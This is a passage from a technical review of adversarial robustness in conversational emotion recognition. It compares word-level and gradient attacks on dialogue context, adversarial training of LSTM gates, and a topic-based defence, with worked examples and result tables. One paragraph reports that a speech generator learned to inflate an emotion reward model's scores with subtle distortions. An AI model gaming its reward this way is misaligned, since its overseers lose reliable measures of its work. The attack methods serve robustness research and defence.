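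With ten misspelled neighbours on each side, changing both parts lowered bcLSTM's F1 by six points more than the two separate losses combined. If the two kinds of damage had been independent, bcLSTM would have kept about 88% of its score after the first and 87% of the remainder after the second, for an F1 of 47.2, but it scored 40.2. The excess was smaller for word replacement, and there was none with three neighbours on each side. On DailyDialog, all four combinations lowered scores by about 4 to 10 points more than the sum of the separate losses, though scores on that dataset vary a good deal between runs.

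A likely reason is that each part can compensate for damage to the other, until both are damaged. Let a be the target's evidence for the correct label over the strongest wrong one, and let b be the same quantity for the context. Suppose that the model simply adds them and answers correctly as long as the total is above zero. If an attacker can remove s from the target's evidence and t from the context's, the model fails under

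a target-only attack if s > a + b

a context-only attack if t > a + b

a joint attack if s + t > a + b

A context-free model has only a, and fails if s > a. With a = b = 2 and s = t = 3, the context-free model fails. Context protects the contextual model against either attack alone, since 3 is less than 4, but not against the joint attack, since 6 is more than 4.

Under a joint attack, the contextual model is left with a − s + b − t and the context-free model with a − s. The contextual model is therefore worse off when t > b, meaning that the attacker has removed more evidence than the context originally supplied and the context now favours a wrong label. Real networks do not simply add evidence, however, and training with context may also reduce a, because the model has less need of the target's own words.

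The misspelling results contain such a reversal. The CNN scored 44.7 with a misspelled target, and misspelled neighbours cannot affect it. When the target and three neighbours on each side were misspelled, bcLSTM scored 48.1, still ahead of the CNN. With five misspelled neighbours on each side it scored 44.3, about level with the CNN, and with ten it scored 40.2, clearly behind. Word replacement produced no reversal on IEMOCAP, where bcLSTM led by 12 points even with ten replaced neighbours on each side.

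These edits were not searches for the worst case, so an attacker who chose words by their effect on the prediction would do more damage, perhaps in different proportions. A search could find the neighbouring word that matters most, which random misspelling usually misses. The potential damage to bcLSTM is large. Misspelling five neighbours on each side lowered its score by only 5.2 points, while replacing the same neighbours with lines of a different emotion lowered it by 14.8.

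DialogueTRM may compensate in the same way, but the published results cannot establish this because Mao and colleagues ran no context-only attack. Under PWWS on IEMOCAP, the joint attack reduced performance by 64.3 points and the target-only attack by 25.6. If a context-only attack reduced it by much less than the 38.7-point difference, the target utterance and its context would each be compensating for the other. A reduction of about 38.7 points would make the model's dependence on context a serious weakness in itself.

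### An experiment to separate the explanations

Three explanations of DialogueTRM's collapse remain open: the joint attacks made more edits, context is a weak point in itself, or target and context compensate for each other until both are damaged. A clearer experiment would set a separate limit for each turn. For a target and five context turns of eight words each, a limit of 25% per turn gives the following attacks:

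| Attack | Edits allowed in the target | Edits allowed in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 2 | 0 |
| Context-only | 0 | 10, at most 2 per turn |
| Joint | 2 | 10, at most 2 per turn |
| Joint with a small budget | 2 in total, in any turn | shared with the target |

If the original joint attacks succeeded mainly by making more edits in the target, the new joint attack should do little more damage than the target-only attack. If context is a weak point in itself, the context-only attack should do a lot of damage. If target and context compensate for each other, attacking either one alone should cause a modest loss, and attacking both should cause a much larger one. The small-budget attack, which can place two edits in the target, two in the context, or one in each, would show where two edits do the most damage.

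The context-only attack should cover both speakers' turns. Mao and colleagues define an utterance's context as the same speaker's earlier utterances. If their software used the same definition, the joint attacks left the other speaker's turns unchanged and so tested only part of the local context.

To test whether reliance on local context causes fragility, researchers could train one architecture several times, hiding the dialogue history in a different share of the training examples each time. Comparing different architectures would not settle the question, because they differ in many other ways. Researchers could measure each version's reliance by replacing the utterances around the target with ones that express a different emotion, and then attack each version. If reliance causes fragility, the performance of the versions that rely most on history should drop the most under the context-only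 attack. It might also drop the least under the target-only attack. A context-free version with the same encoder would show whether context does more good than harm overall.

Each attack would need a control that makes the same number of random edits in the same turns. Without it, a large drop in performance could mean either that the search is effective or that the model handles any altered text badly. The attacks should target the same utterances in every version, with enough queries to search the longer input as thoroughly as the short one.

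Correct labels are harder to obtain. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of the four main datasets and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five labels agreed for only 35% of utterances, and those were mostly neutral. Average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.27 on IEMOCAP and 0.14 on EmoryNLP. An experiment restricted to clear cases would therefore mostly test neutral utterances, while one that used every utterance would count many debatable label changes as errors.

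Ben Khalifa and colleagues also scored models by a more lenient rule, under which a prediction is correct if at least one annotator chose it. Applying this rule to attacks would require people to label the edited dialogues as well as the originals. An attack would then succeed only if no annotator chose the model's new label for the edited version. This would remove many doubtful successes but also hide some real errors, because four or five annotators who disagree can choose most of the labels in a six-label list.

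Language models could do some of this checking more cheaply. Ben Khalifa and colleagues asked several models whether a given emotion was plausible for an utterance in its dialogue. The highest agreement with the human annotators on IEMOCAP was a kappa of 0.49. A model used this way would read the same altered turns as the classifier, so the same edits might mislead it. Human readers would still have to check at least a sample.

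### Newer models and altered dialogue history

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched for worst-case changes to the dialogue history given to a language model doing ERC. The closest studies remove the history, replace it with unrelated talk, or add errors to the whole transcript.

Zhu and colleagues removed the dialogue history from the adapted vision-language model inside CLEAR without retraining it. Macro F1 fell by 5.94 points on MELD and by 2.07 on IEMOCAP. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' 2023 system lost far more performance on IEMOCAP than on MELD without its context module. The metrics and methods differ, but on IEMOCAP, CLEAR seems to depend much less on dialogue history than its predecessors did.

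One reason may be that CLEAR also has the images of the speaker's face and the description of the voice, and removing either reduced performance. An attacker who can edit only the transcript leaves the face and voice unchanged, so these inputs are a practical example of the outside information in step 4 of the fragility argument. Still, the small loss on IEMOCAP doesn't show that CLEAR would withstand a misleading history, because lines of another emotion were far more damaging to bcLSTM than missing neighbours were.

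*Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context* tested a speech model with the wrong history. The model averages the sound features of the preceding 25 seconds and adds the result to the target's features. Its average accuracy on IEMOCAP was 79.08% with the true history and 68.38% without context. Accuracy was 69.82% when the history came from another conversation between the same two speakers, and 70.09% when it was a random mixture of their other utterances. Shuffling the order of the true history gave 75.87%.

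An unrelated history therefore removed the benefit of context but did no further harm, whereas bcLSTM with neighbours of a different emotion performed far worse than the classifier that reads only the target. Averaging may limit the harm, because 25 seconds hold five or six utterances and no single one can dominate the average. But the unrelated utterances were not chosen for their emotion, so some would have matched the target's mood by chance. The model may also have trained on unrelated histories, in which case it could have learned to ignore them, and the result would be weak evidence about how a model handles a false history for the first time.

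Transcription errors test how models handle ordinary noise in both the target utterance and its context. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B transcripts of IEMOCAP from three speech recognisers, with ten preceding utterances in each prompt. Macro F1 was 0.567 on the correct transcripts, 0.532 with HuBERT-large, 0.503 with wav2vec 2.0 and 0.487 with Whisper-tiny, a relative drop of up to 14%. Because the errors affected the whole conversation, the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the target rather than its context.

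Wang and colleagues then added labelled examples from MELD and EmoryNLP to the prompt, including the utterance most similar to the target, in several paraphrases. Scores rose to 0.558, 0.532 and 0.489 on the three noisy transcripts. Like the global view of Mao and colleagues, these examples come from outside the dialogue. The gain was smallest on the worst transcripts, at 0.002, possibly because the search for a similar utterance starts from the garbled target, so errors in the target can affect which example is chosen.

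*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) proposes having a language model compare the speech recogniser's alternative transcriptions, correct the errors, and then explain the likely emotion before naming it. This could help with recognition errors, because the right word is often among the alternatives. But if an attacker edits a stored transcript, the model has no alternatives to compare, and a fluent synonym gives it no obvious error to correct.

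Language models may be more vulnerable to misleading statements than to misspelled words. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) used 1,195 dialogues between a person seeking help and a supporter, each with a query containing an extreme or moderate false claim about the seeker's emotion. The models were often inconsistent, especially when the claim was moderate. Because the false claims were in the query, the results may reflect a tendency to agree with the user more than a misreading of the conversation. An ERC experiment could put a similar claim in the dialogue itself, for example by having one speaker tell another, "You seem annoyed."

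Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text may not keep that text from hurting its performance. In *The Personalization Trap*, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku did substantially worse on a test of emotional understanding when unrelated questions and answers came first, even though the prompt told them to ignore that material.

*FLUKE* (2025) reports results on a related task, deciding whether the last turn of a dialogue contradicts the earlier ones. Language models were generally more robust to small linguistic edits than older pretrained models, but every model was sensitive to negation, and most were sensitive to swaps of grammatical role, such as who did what to whom. According to *FLUKE*, the models tended to rely more on whether the words of the last turn matched the context than on whether the two were logically compatible. In ERC, a similar reliance would mean matching the target's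 wording to the emotional words around it, which a context-only attack could exploit.

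## Adversarial training on the representation of context

Developers can train a classifier on altered dialogues as well as test it on them. For each training example, adversarial training finds the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right label despite that change. In 2023, Hu and colleagues applied this method to the context module of an ERC model, perturbing numbers inside the network rather than words.

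### Minimising the worst-case loss

Let x be the vector that represents an input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is high when the model is wrong. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over r of ℓ(x + r, y; θ) ], with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

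Here r is the perturbation, ‖r‖ is its length and ε is the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's.

Solving the inner problem exactly for every example at every training step would take far too long. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used a shortcut that Goodfellow and others had developed for images. For a small r, the loss is close to a straight slope:

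ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · r

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. Only the last term depends on r. It equals ‖g‖ times ‖r‖ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when r points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget:

r = ε g / ‖g‖

The estimated loss then rises by ε‖g‖. Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, just as ordinary training does to update the parameters.

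Suppose that an invented classifier chooses between joy and neutral from two numbers, and gives joy the probability σ(s), where s = 1.2x₁ − 1.6x₂ and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An utterance with the label joy has x = (1.5, 0.5). This gives s = 1.0 and a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the loss is

g = −(1 − 0.73) · (1.2, −1.6) = (−0.32, 0.43)

The gradient has length 0.54, and dividing by it gives the direction (−0.6, 0.8). With ε = 0.6, the perturbation is (−0.36, 0.48) and the utterance moves to (1.14, 0.98). Now s = −0.2, so the probability of joy is 0.45 and the classifier predicts neutral. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.80. The straight-line estimate of 0.64 was too low because the loss curves upwards.

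The vector (0.48, 0.36) is just as long, but adding it leaves s at exactly 1.0 because it is perpendicular to the gradient. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, which Miyato and colleagues give as the reason adversarial training differs from training on noisy examples. Hu and colleagues' utterance vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so typically only about 1/32 of a random vector's length points along the gradient. In Miyato and colleagues' tests on film reviews, every adversarial method beat every method that used random perturbations.

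Miyato and colleagues added their perturbations to word vectors, which they first rescaled to a standard size. Without this rescaling, the model could have learned word vectors so large that a perturbation of length ε no longer mattered. A variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews lowered the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%.

They proposed the method only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They did not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed word vector "does not map to any word" and an attacker presumably has no access to the word-vector layer.

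### Perturbing the gates and the memory cell

The simplest way to use this method in ERC is to perturb the vector of each utterance before it enters the context module. Hu and colleagues argue that this interferes with the relations between utterances. In the exchange between Estelle and Joey, for example, the perturbation might push "Really?!" towards anger and "Yeah!" towards sadness. The two vectors would no longer fit together as question and answer, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn less from context.

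Their alternative, contextual adversarial training, perturbs the inner workings of the LSTM that reads the dialogue. At utterance t, an LSTM updates a memory m and computes an output h:

mₜ = kₜ · mₜ₋₁ + iₜ · aₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(mₜ)

The new content aₜ comes from the current utterance and the previous output. The three gates are numbers between 0 and 1. The gate kₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, iₜ how much new content to add, and oₜ how much of the memory to pass on. Hu and colleagues perturb all three gates and the memory cell.

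Suppose one entry of the memory is −2.0 after several angry turns, the gate kₜ is 0.9 and the new utterance adds 0.4. The new value is −1.4. If a perturbation lowers the gate to 0.6, the value becomes −0.8, and the memory loses much of the anger. The same change would have no effect if the memory had been empty, so its effect depends on the earlier utterances.

The argument against perturbing utterance vectors is weaker than it first seems. The gradient for each utterance vector passes through the context module, so it depends on the neighbouring utterances. The new method also does not ensure that the perturbed gates correspond to a coherent conversation. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on results. The table shows weighted F1 on unchanged test data, averaged over five runs. All four versions also use the contrastive loss that Hu and colleagues propose.

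| Perturbation during training | IEMOCAP | MELD | EmoryNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.32 | 65.95 | 38.93 |
| Random, in the gates and memory | 68.28 | 65.70 | 39.16 |
| Adversarial, in the utterance vectors | 68.95 | 65.69 | 38.58 |
| Adversarial, in the gates and memory | 69.22 | 66.45 | 39.65 |

On IEMOCAP, the two adversarial methods score too close together to tell which is better, since the one that perturbs utterance vectors varied by 1.03 points between runs. On MELD and EmoryNLP, perturbing the utterance vectors gave lower scores than using no perturbation, while perturbing the gates and memory gave higher scores.

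*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) supports the idea that the location of the perturbation matters. It found that the standard method is very good at fooling a pretrained language model's final classifier but may hardly affect the encoder beneath it. Training can then produce poor results or be no better than training with random noise.

### The contrastive loss

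Hu and colleagues add a second loss that compares utterances with one another. Let zᵢ be the network's representation of utterance i, and let S(i) be the other utterances in the same training batch that have the same label. The contrastive loss for utterance i is the average, over every e in S(i), of

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₑ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all other utterances a in the batch. The temperature τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between more and less similar utterances. The loss is low when utterances with the same emotion are close together and those with different emotions are further apart.

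Suppose a happy utterance is in a batch with three others, and its similarity is 0.8 to another happy utterance, 0.6 to an excited one and 0.1 to a sad one. The fraction in the formula is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation lowers the first similarity to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.32. Training on the perturbed utterance moves its representation back towards that of the other happy utterance.

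Each training step goes as follows:

1. The network processes the original dialogues. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for classification, plus λ times the contrastive loss.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of this combined loss at the gates and memory.
3. The network processes the same dialogues again, with a perturbation of length ε in the direction of the gradient.
4. The combined loss on the perturbed dialogues, with its own λ, is added to the first, and the parameters change so as to lower the total.

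Contrastive learning can pull utterances of the same emotion so close together that finer differences between them disappear. Hu and colleagues intend the perturbed utterances to spread each emotion out again, but their measurements are stronger evidence of better separation between emotions than of a wider spread within each one. On MELD, the silhouette coefficient, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart, rose from 0.24 to 0.31, and they describe the clusters in their plots as tighter.

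By itself, the contrastive loss raised F1 on clean data only slightly, from 68.17 to 68.32 on IEMOCAP and from 65.64 to 65.95 on MELD. Adding the perturbed dialogues brought the scores to 69.22 and 66.45.

### Scores under perturbation

Hu and colleagues measured robustness by using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to perturb the gates and memory while the model processed the test dialogues. They compared three ways of training the same network: ordinary training with cross-entropy, standard adversarial training on the utterance vectors, and their full method. The tables show weighted F1 at each perturbation strength ε, and the last row averages the scores at strengths above zero.

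| Strength on MELD | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.64 | 65.69 | 66.45 |
| 1 | 54.78 | 54.29 | 62.03 |
| 2 | 47.59 | 48.00 | 59.96 |
| 4 | 37.66 | 40.59 | 56.35 |
| 8 | 28.71 | 33.68 | 50.88 |
| 16 | 22.29 | 28.80 | 44.69 |
| 32 | 18.54 | 26.09 | 37.69 |
| Average | 34.93 | 38.58 | 51.93 |

| Strength on IEMOCAP | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Full method |
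|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.17 | 68.55 | 69.22 |
| 0.125 | 63.50 | 63.10 | 64.59 |
| 0.25 | 60.23 | 59.98 | 61.76 |
| 0.5 | 55.20 | 55.00 | 57.41 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 48.76 | 49.81 |
| 2 | 35.49 | 39.95 | 40.77 |
| 4 | 27.83 | 32.31 | 32.80 |
| Average | 48.04 | 49.85 | 51.19 |

On MELD, the ordinary model lost 10.9 points at strength 1 and the full method lost 4.4. Based on Ben Khalifa and colleagues' dataset counts, a classifier that always predicted "neutral" would have a weighted F1 of about 31 on MELD. The ordinary model fell below that level at strength 8 and the model with standard adversarial training at 16, while the full method was still above it at 32.

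On IEMOCAP, the full method averaged only 1.34 points higher than standard adversarial training. Half of this lead was present without any attack, where the clean scores differed by 0.67. At strength 4, both methods kept about 47% of their clean score. Standard adversarial training was slightly worse than ordinary training up to strength 0.5 and helped only against larger perturbations.

### Why MELD gained more than IEMOCAP

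Hu and colleagues attribute the larger gain on MELD to its short dialogues. They argue that any two utterances in a short dialogue are more likely to be strongly correlated, and that their method learns more varied features from this limited context. They say standard adversarial training gives weaker results because it damages the relations between utterances.

They did not test this explanation, and other evidence fits it poorly. If neighbouring utterances in MELD were strongly correlated in ways that matter for emotion, context should help a classifier, but removing the context module lowered performance by less than a point. The emotion labels of neighbouring utterances are also less correlated in MELD than in IEMOCAP, where a single emotion usually lasts for several utterances.

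The different ranges of attack strength cannot explain the gap either. At strengths 1, 2 and 4, which both tests include, the full method beat the better of the other two methods by 7.3, 12.0 and 15.8 points on MELD, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 on IEMOCAP. The training budget was 5 on both datasets, so every attack on IEMOCAP was weaker than the perturbations used in training. That should have favoured the full method.

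Dialogue length may also matter because an LSTM multiplies its memory by the gate kₜ at every utterance, so errors in the gate build up. If a perturbation lowers the gate from 0.95 to 0.90 throughout, the share of an old memory that survives ten utterances falls from 60% to 35%. After fifty utterances, it falls from 8% to 0.5%. Small perturbations could thus do more damage in IEMOCAP's long dialogues, and training might be less able to prevent it. At strength 1, the ordinary model lost twice as many points on IEMOCAP as on MELD. But the two networks also differed in other ways, including the number of LSTM layers (two for IEMOCAP, one for MELD), so dialogue length may not explain the larger loss.

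One could test whether dialogue length is responsible by cutting the IEMOCAP dialogues into pieces of ten utterances, then training and testing the same network on them. If length is responsible, the full method's lead should grow.

The full method differs from standard adversarial training by perturbing the gates and memory and by adding the contrastive loss. Hu and colleagues report no robustness scores for a model trained with the new perturbations and cross-entropy alone, so the 13-point average lead on MELD could come from either change or from both together.

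### What the robustness test leaves open

The test uses nearly the same perturbation as the full method's training, which perturbs the gates and memory. Standard adversarial training perturbs the utterance vectors instead, so the comparison favours the full method. A fairer comparison would also test both methods on perturbed utterance vectors.

The test doesn't isolate context, although Hu and colleagues call the result context robustness. The target utterance passes through the same gates and memory as its neighbours, so perturbing those components can also damage what the model has learned from the target. On MELD, the ordinary model lost 10.9 points at strength 1 although it gains only about one point from context, which gives some reason to suspect such damage. The drop doesn't prove it, because misleading context can do more harm than missing context. Perturbing the network only while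 it reads the neighbours would be a more direct test.

The attack also takes a single gradient step. In the two-number example this finds the worst perturbation, because the score s changes at the same rate everywhere. In an LSTM the gradient changes along the way, so an attacker who takes many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, may find a more damaging perturbation of the same length. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) cites earlier image experiments in which repeated small steps produced better adversarial examples than a single step, except at high strengths.

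Single-step training can also fail in a way that a single-step test would miss. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes multi-step training as the most popular defence and single-step training as a substitute that needs less computation. It also cites work on preventing a failure in which the model overfits and the search inside the training loop collapses. The gradient then no longer leads to a damaging perturbation, even though one exists nearby. Hu and colleagues' scores fall steadily as the perturbation strength rises, so they show no sign of this failure, but a multi-step attack would be better evidence.

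The scale of the network's internal signals is also uncertain. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their word vectors so that the model couldn't make the perturbations insignificant. Hu and colleagues describe no such step for the gates and memory. If training on perturbed dialogues made these signals larger, a perturbation of length 8 would be smaller relative to the signals in the full method's network than in the ordinary one. Reporting each perturbation's length as a share of the signal's length would resolve this uncertainty.

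A perturbed hidden state may not correspond to any sentence, but a person in a chat can change only words. Word-level attacks such as PWWS or TextFooler reach the context module through RoBERTa's utterance vectors. Because Hu and colleagues keep RoBERTa frozen, adversarial training cannot make it less sensitive to wording, but it might still help the context module cope with the shifted vectors. Researchers could test this by running joint word-level attacks on the ordinary and adversarially trained models and measuring how far the word changes move the gates and memory compared with the perturbation budget used in training.

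### The 2021 precedent

In a footnote, Hu and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is the "first attempt to introduce the idea of adversarial training into the ERC task". But Zhang and Chai had already trained an ERC model this way in their workshop paper *COIN* (2021). They joined the text, sound and video features of each utterance into one vector, added a gradient perturbation of length 5, and trained on the sum of the losses for the original and perturbed features. Perturbing the gates and memory of the context network may still have been new in 2023.

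COIN gives each speaker a separate recurrent network and lets the two interact at every step. It reached an F1 of 65.37 on IEMOCAP. Zhang and Chai also added adversarial training to three older models, with mixed results on unchanged test data:

| Model | F1 without adversarial training | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 63.5 | 64.18 |
| DialogueRNN | 62.75 | 60.72 |
| DialogueGCN | 64.18 | 59.38 |

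They suggest that separate networks for each speaker limit the noise from the rest of the conversation, which would explain why ICON improved and the other two did not. However, the scores without adversarial training appear to come from the original papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the change.

*Watch the Speakers* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite for DialogueRNN. Adding a one-step adversarial loss raised its F1 on IEMOCAP from 62.75 to 63.61, and four other models improved as well. One possible reason is that Zhang and Chai weighted the original and perturbed losses equally, while Lei and colleagues gave the perturbed loss about a twentieth the weight of the original. They also used features from RoBERTa, a stronger text encoder.

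### Later methods and their tests

Lei and colleagues present their adversarial loss as a way to make speaker modelling more robust, but the only evidence in their section on robustness is F1 scores on unchanged data. In their own model, HCAN, the loss added 0.18 points on IEMOCAP, 0.32 on MELD and 0.38 on EmoryNLP. Gains of this size could come from better regularisation, and they do not show how the model behaves under attack.

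The four ERC papers compare as follows:

| Paper | What the training changes | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chai, 2021 | Text, sound and video features | Clean data only |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Gates and memory of the context LSTM | Clean data and one-step perturbations of the gates and memory |
| Lei and colleagues, 2023 | Internal representations | Clean data only |
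| Mao and colleagues, 2023 | No adversarial perturbation; adds a topic representation | Clean data and three word-level attacks |

Related work on emotion in video has used the term "adversarial" more broadly. In *Learning Robust Multi-Modal Representation for Multi-Label Emotion Recognition*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to hide the most emotional words or video frames, so that the classifier had to learn from the remaining evidence. They also perturbed the model's parameters. Both strategies improved benchmark scores. Hiding the most emotional words of the target utterance could also help train an ERC model, but their task does not involve using the surrounding turns of a dialogue.

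We found no ERC method from 2025 or 2026 with a published test under deliberate attack, though one may exist. *RAMer* (Yang et al., 2025) uses an adversarial model for conversations with several speakers, where speech, video or text may be missing. Its main results are scores on three standard benchmarks, and the comparisons for CLEAR also use only clean data.

*RRPO* (2025) uses gradient perturbations in a neighbouring field, speech generation. It trains a speech generator with a reward model that judges the emotion in the generator's output. The generator can learn to earn higher rewards by adding subtle distortions that make the speech sound worse. To prevent this, *RRPO* trains the reward model on one-step perturbations of its high-level emotional features, much as Hu and colleagues perturb internal signals instead of raw input.

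*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) tested an adversarially trained model that rates emotions in music. Under attack, its ratings for tension and tenderness moved much less than those of the model without adversarial training, but the two models' ratings for anger and energy looked more alike. Hu and colleagues report only one average over all emotions at each attack strength, which could hide similar differences between emotions in ERC.

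## Adding a topic representation drawn from the whole vocabulary

Adversarial training changes the examples a model learns from, whereas FATRER, a 2023 model by Mao and colleagues, changes the classifier's input. It describes each utterance with a second vector, built from topics. A topic is a set of weights over words, which might be high for "happy" and "glad" and almost zero for most others. FATRER's topics cover every word in its vocabulary, and this global view should make the model less sensitive to edits in a dialogue.

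FATRER differs from its baseline, the text-only DialogueTRM, only in the topic vector and the loss that trains it.

### Building the topic vector

FATRER uses attention twice. Attention compares one vector with a set of others by multiplying them, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Let eᵥ be the vector of word v, taken from BERT's embedding layer and adjusted in training, and let H be its length in numbers. For topic k, the first attention step compares the topic's vector from the previous training step, z̃ₖ, with every word:

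βₖᵥ = softmax over all words v of (z̃ₖ · eᵥ / √H)

zₖ = Σ βₖᵥ eᵥ

The new topic vector zₖ is a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The weights are computed from the previous step's topic vector, because computing them from zₖ, which depends on the weights, would be circular.

The second step describes an utterance. Let γᵥ be the share of its words that are word v. The model averages the utterance's word vectors, compares the average b with each topic, and mixes the topics accordingly:

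b = Σ γᵥ eᵥ

αₖ = softmax over all topics k of (b · zₖ / √H)

t = Σ αₖ zₖ

In the full model, a gate combines t with a second version computed from the previous step's topics. Both sets of topics are fixed once training ends. FATRER concatenates the gate's output with BERT's utterance vector and passes the longer vector to the Transformer that processes the conversation.

This version, FATRER-multi, allows an utterance to have several topics. FATRER-single uses only one, which it draws at random according to α during training and selects by highest weight afterwards.

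### One replaced word

In this invented example, each word vector has two numbers. The first topic's weight is split equally between "happy", at (5, 1), and "news", at (1, 1), so its vector is their average, (3, 1). The second topic's weight is split equally between "sorry", at (1, 5), and "news", so its vector is (1, 3).

An attacker replaces "happy" in the utterance "I'm really happy about it" with "glad", whose vector in this model is (2, 2). The vectors of the other four words add up to (2, 1).

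| Word used | Average b | Weight of the happy topic | Weight of the sorry topic | Topic vector t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.20 | (2.61, 1.39) |
| glad | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.43 | (2.14, 1.86) |

The topic vector always lies on the line between the two topics, which are 2.83 apart, so no edit can move it further than that. With any number of topics, the limit is

‖t′ − t‖ ≤ ½ Σ |α′ₖ − αₖ| · D

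where t′ and α′ belong to the edited utterance and D is the largest distance between two topics. Half the sum of the changes in weight is at most 1, so the vector can never move further than D. If the attacker found a very unusual word at (−50, 50), b would move by 14.7 but t by only 2.3.

The limit does little to reduce the effect of ordinary replacements. In the table, b moves by 0.63 and t by 0.66, so the topic vector moves slightly more than the plain average of the words. It moves much less when one topic dominates. If the happy topic had started with a weight of 0.98, the same replacement would have lowered it to 0.94 and moved t by 0.11. In FATRER-single, the topic vector would not move in this case because the happy topic would still have the higher weight, but it would move the full 2.83 if another topic overtook it.

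A limit on distance also does not guarantee a correct label. In the example, the furthest point the attacker can reach is the "sorry" topic itself.

A more basic problem with the global view is that the vocabulary and the topics are the same for every utterance, so they contain no evidence about whether a particular speaker is happy. All of that evidence is in the topic weights, which the model computes from words that the attacker can change. In a one-word reply such as "Yeah", a single replacement changes the whole of b. The edited word also still reaches BERT, whose vector is the other part of the input.

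Topics could still help by discarding differences that do not matter for emotion. If the model learns to give "happy" and "glad" similar topic weights, swapping them will barely change t, even if BERT's vector changes a lot.

### A loss that multiplies two errors

Mao and colleagues train the topics on two tasks, predicting the emotion and reconstructing the utterance's words. The topics assign word v the probability

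Pᵥ = Σ αₖ βₖᵥ

and the reconstruction loss δ measures how far these probabilities are from the actual shares of the words, averaged over the utterances of the dialogue:

δ = average of Σ γᵥ log(γᵥ / Pᵥ)

If an utterance has five different words, each has a share of 0.2. If the topics give each word a probability of 0.001, the loss is log 200, or about 5.3, regardless of word order.

Most models with two tasks add the losses. FATRER multiplies the classification loss ℓ by the reconstruction loss, with a constant μ that sets the overall speed of training:

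L = μ · ℓ · δ

By the product rule, the gradient is

∇L = μ (δ ∇ℓ + ℓ ∇δ)

Each loss therefore sets how strongly the model learns from the other. If ℓ is 0.5 and δ is 4, the emotion labels have a weight of 4 and the words a weight of 0.5. Once the model fits the training labels and ℓ falls to 0.01, it almost stops learning from the words. The labels keep their high weight as long as reconstruction remains poor, which is likely when a limited number of topics must reproduce thousands of short utterances.

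The labels appear to have shaped the topics as intended. Mao and colleagues compared the 15 strongest words in some of FATRER's topics with those from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that uses no labels, and found more emotional words in FATRER's topics.

### Gains under attack

The table shows FATRER-multi's accuracy after each attack in percent, with the gain over the baseline in points.

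| Attack | IEMOCAP, target-only | IEMOCAP, joint | MELD, target-only | MELD, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 46.14 (+3.37) | 15.00 (+10.90) | 31.68 (+2.77) | 17.23 (+6.14) |
| TextFooler | 31.88 (+9.50) | 19.13 (+12.13) | 17.43 (+6.14) | 12.28 (+7.33) |
| TextBugger | 44.75 (+6.14) | 22.50 (+16.00) | 38.61 (+3.07) | 26.28 (+2.90) |

FATRER-multi beats the baseline in all twelve comparisons. Mao and colleagues claim that its advantage is clearer when the attack disrupts the context. In points, the advantage is larger in five of the six pairs, all except TextBugger on MELD. Still, the joint PWWS attack on IEMOCAP reduces FATRER-multi's accuracy to 15.00%, worse than random guessing among six labels.

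Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. If the target-only attacks on IEMOCAP covered about 505 utterances, as the published percentages suggest, the gain under PWWS comes from 17 utterances (233 correct instead of 216). Even if the models were equally robust, two independent samples of that size would differ by at least that much over a quarter of the time. Comparing the models on the same utterances would be more precise, but the paper does not give results by utterance. The gain under TextFooler comes from 48 utterances and is much harder to attribute to chance.

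The number of utterances in the joint attacks is unclear, but even with only 200 per model, sampling alone would be unlikely to explain a rise from 4.10% to 15.00%. Differences between training runs cannot be ruled out as an explanation, because the tables give one score per model and no measure of spread.

### Removing each component

Mao and colleagues first removed the reconstruction loss but kept the topic vector, then removed the topic vector too, which leaves the baseline. The attack scores match those for PWWS. The clean scores are micro F1.

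| Model | IEMOCAP, joint | IEMOCAP, target-only | IEMOCAP, clean | MELD, joint | MELD, target-only | MELD, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATRER-multi | 15.00 | 46.14 | 69.69 | 17.23 | 31.68 | 66.28 |
| FATRER-multi, no reconstruction loss | 7.04 | 45.15 | 69.38 | 14.06 | 31.09 | 64.98 |
| FATRER-single | 14.56 | 45.74 | 68.58 | 14.65 | 30.89 | 65.32 |
| FATRER-single, no reconstruction loss | 9.03 | 44.36 | 68.58 | 13.27 | 30.69 | 65.19 |
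| Baseline | 4.10 | 42.77 | 68.41 | 11.09 | 28.91 | 64.60 |

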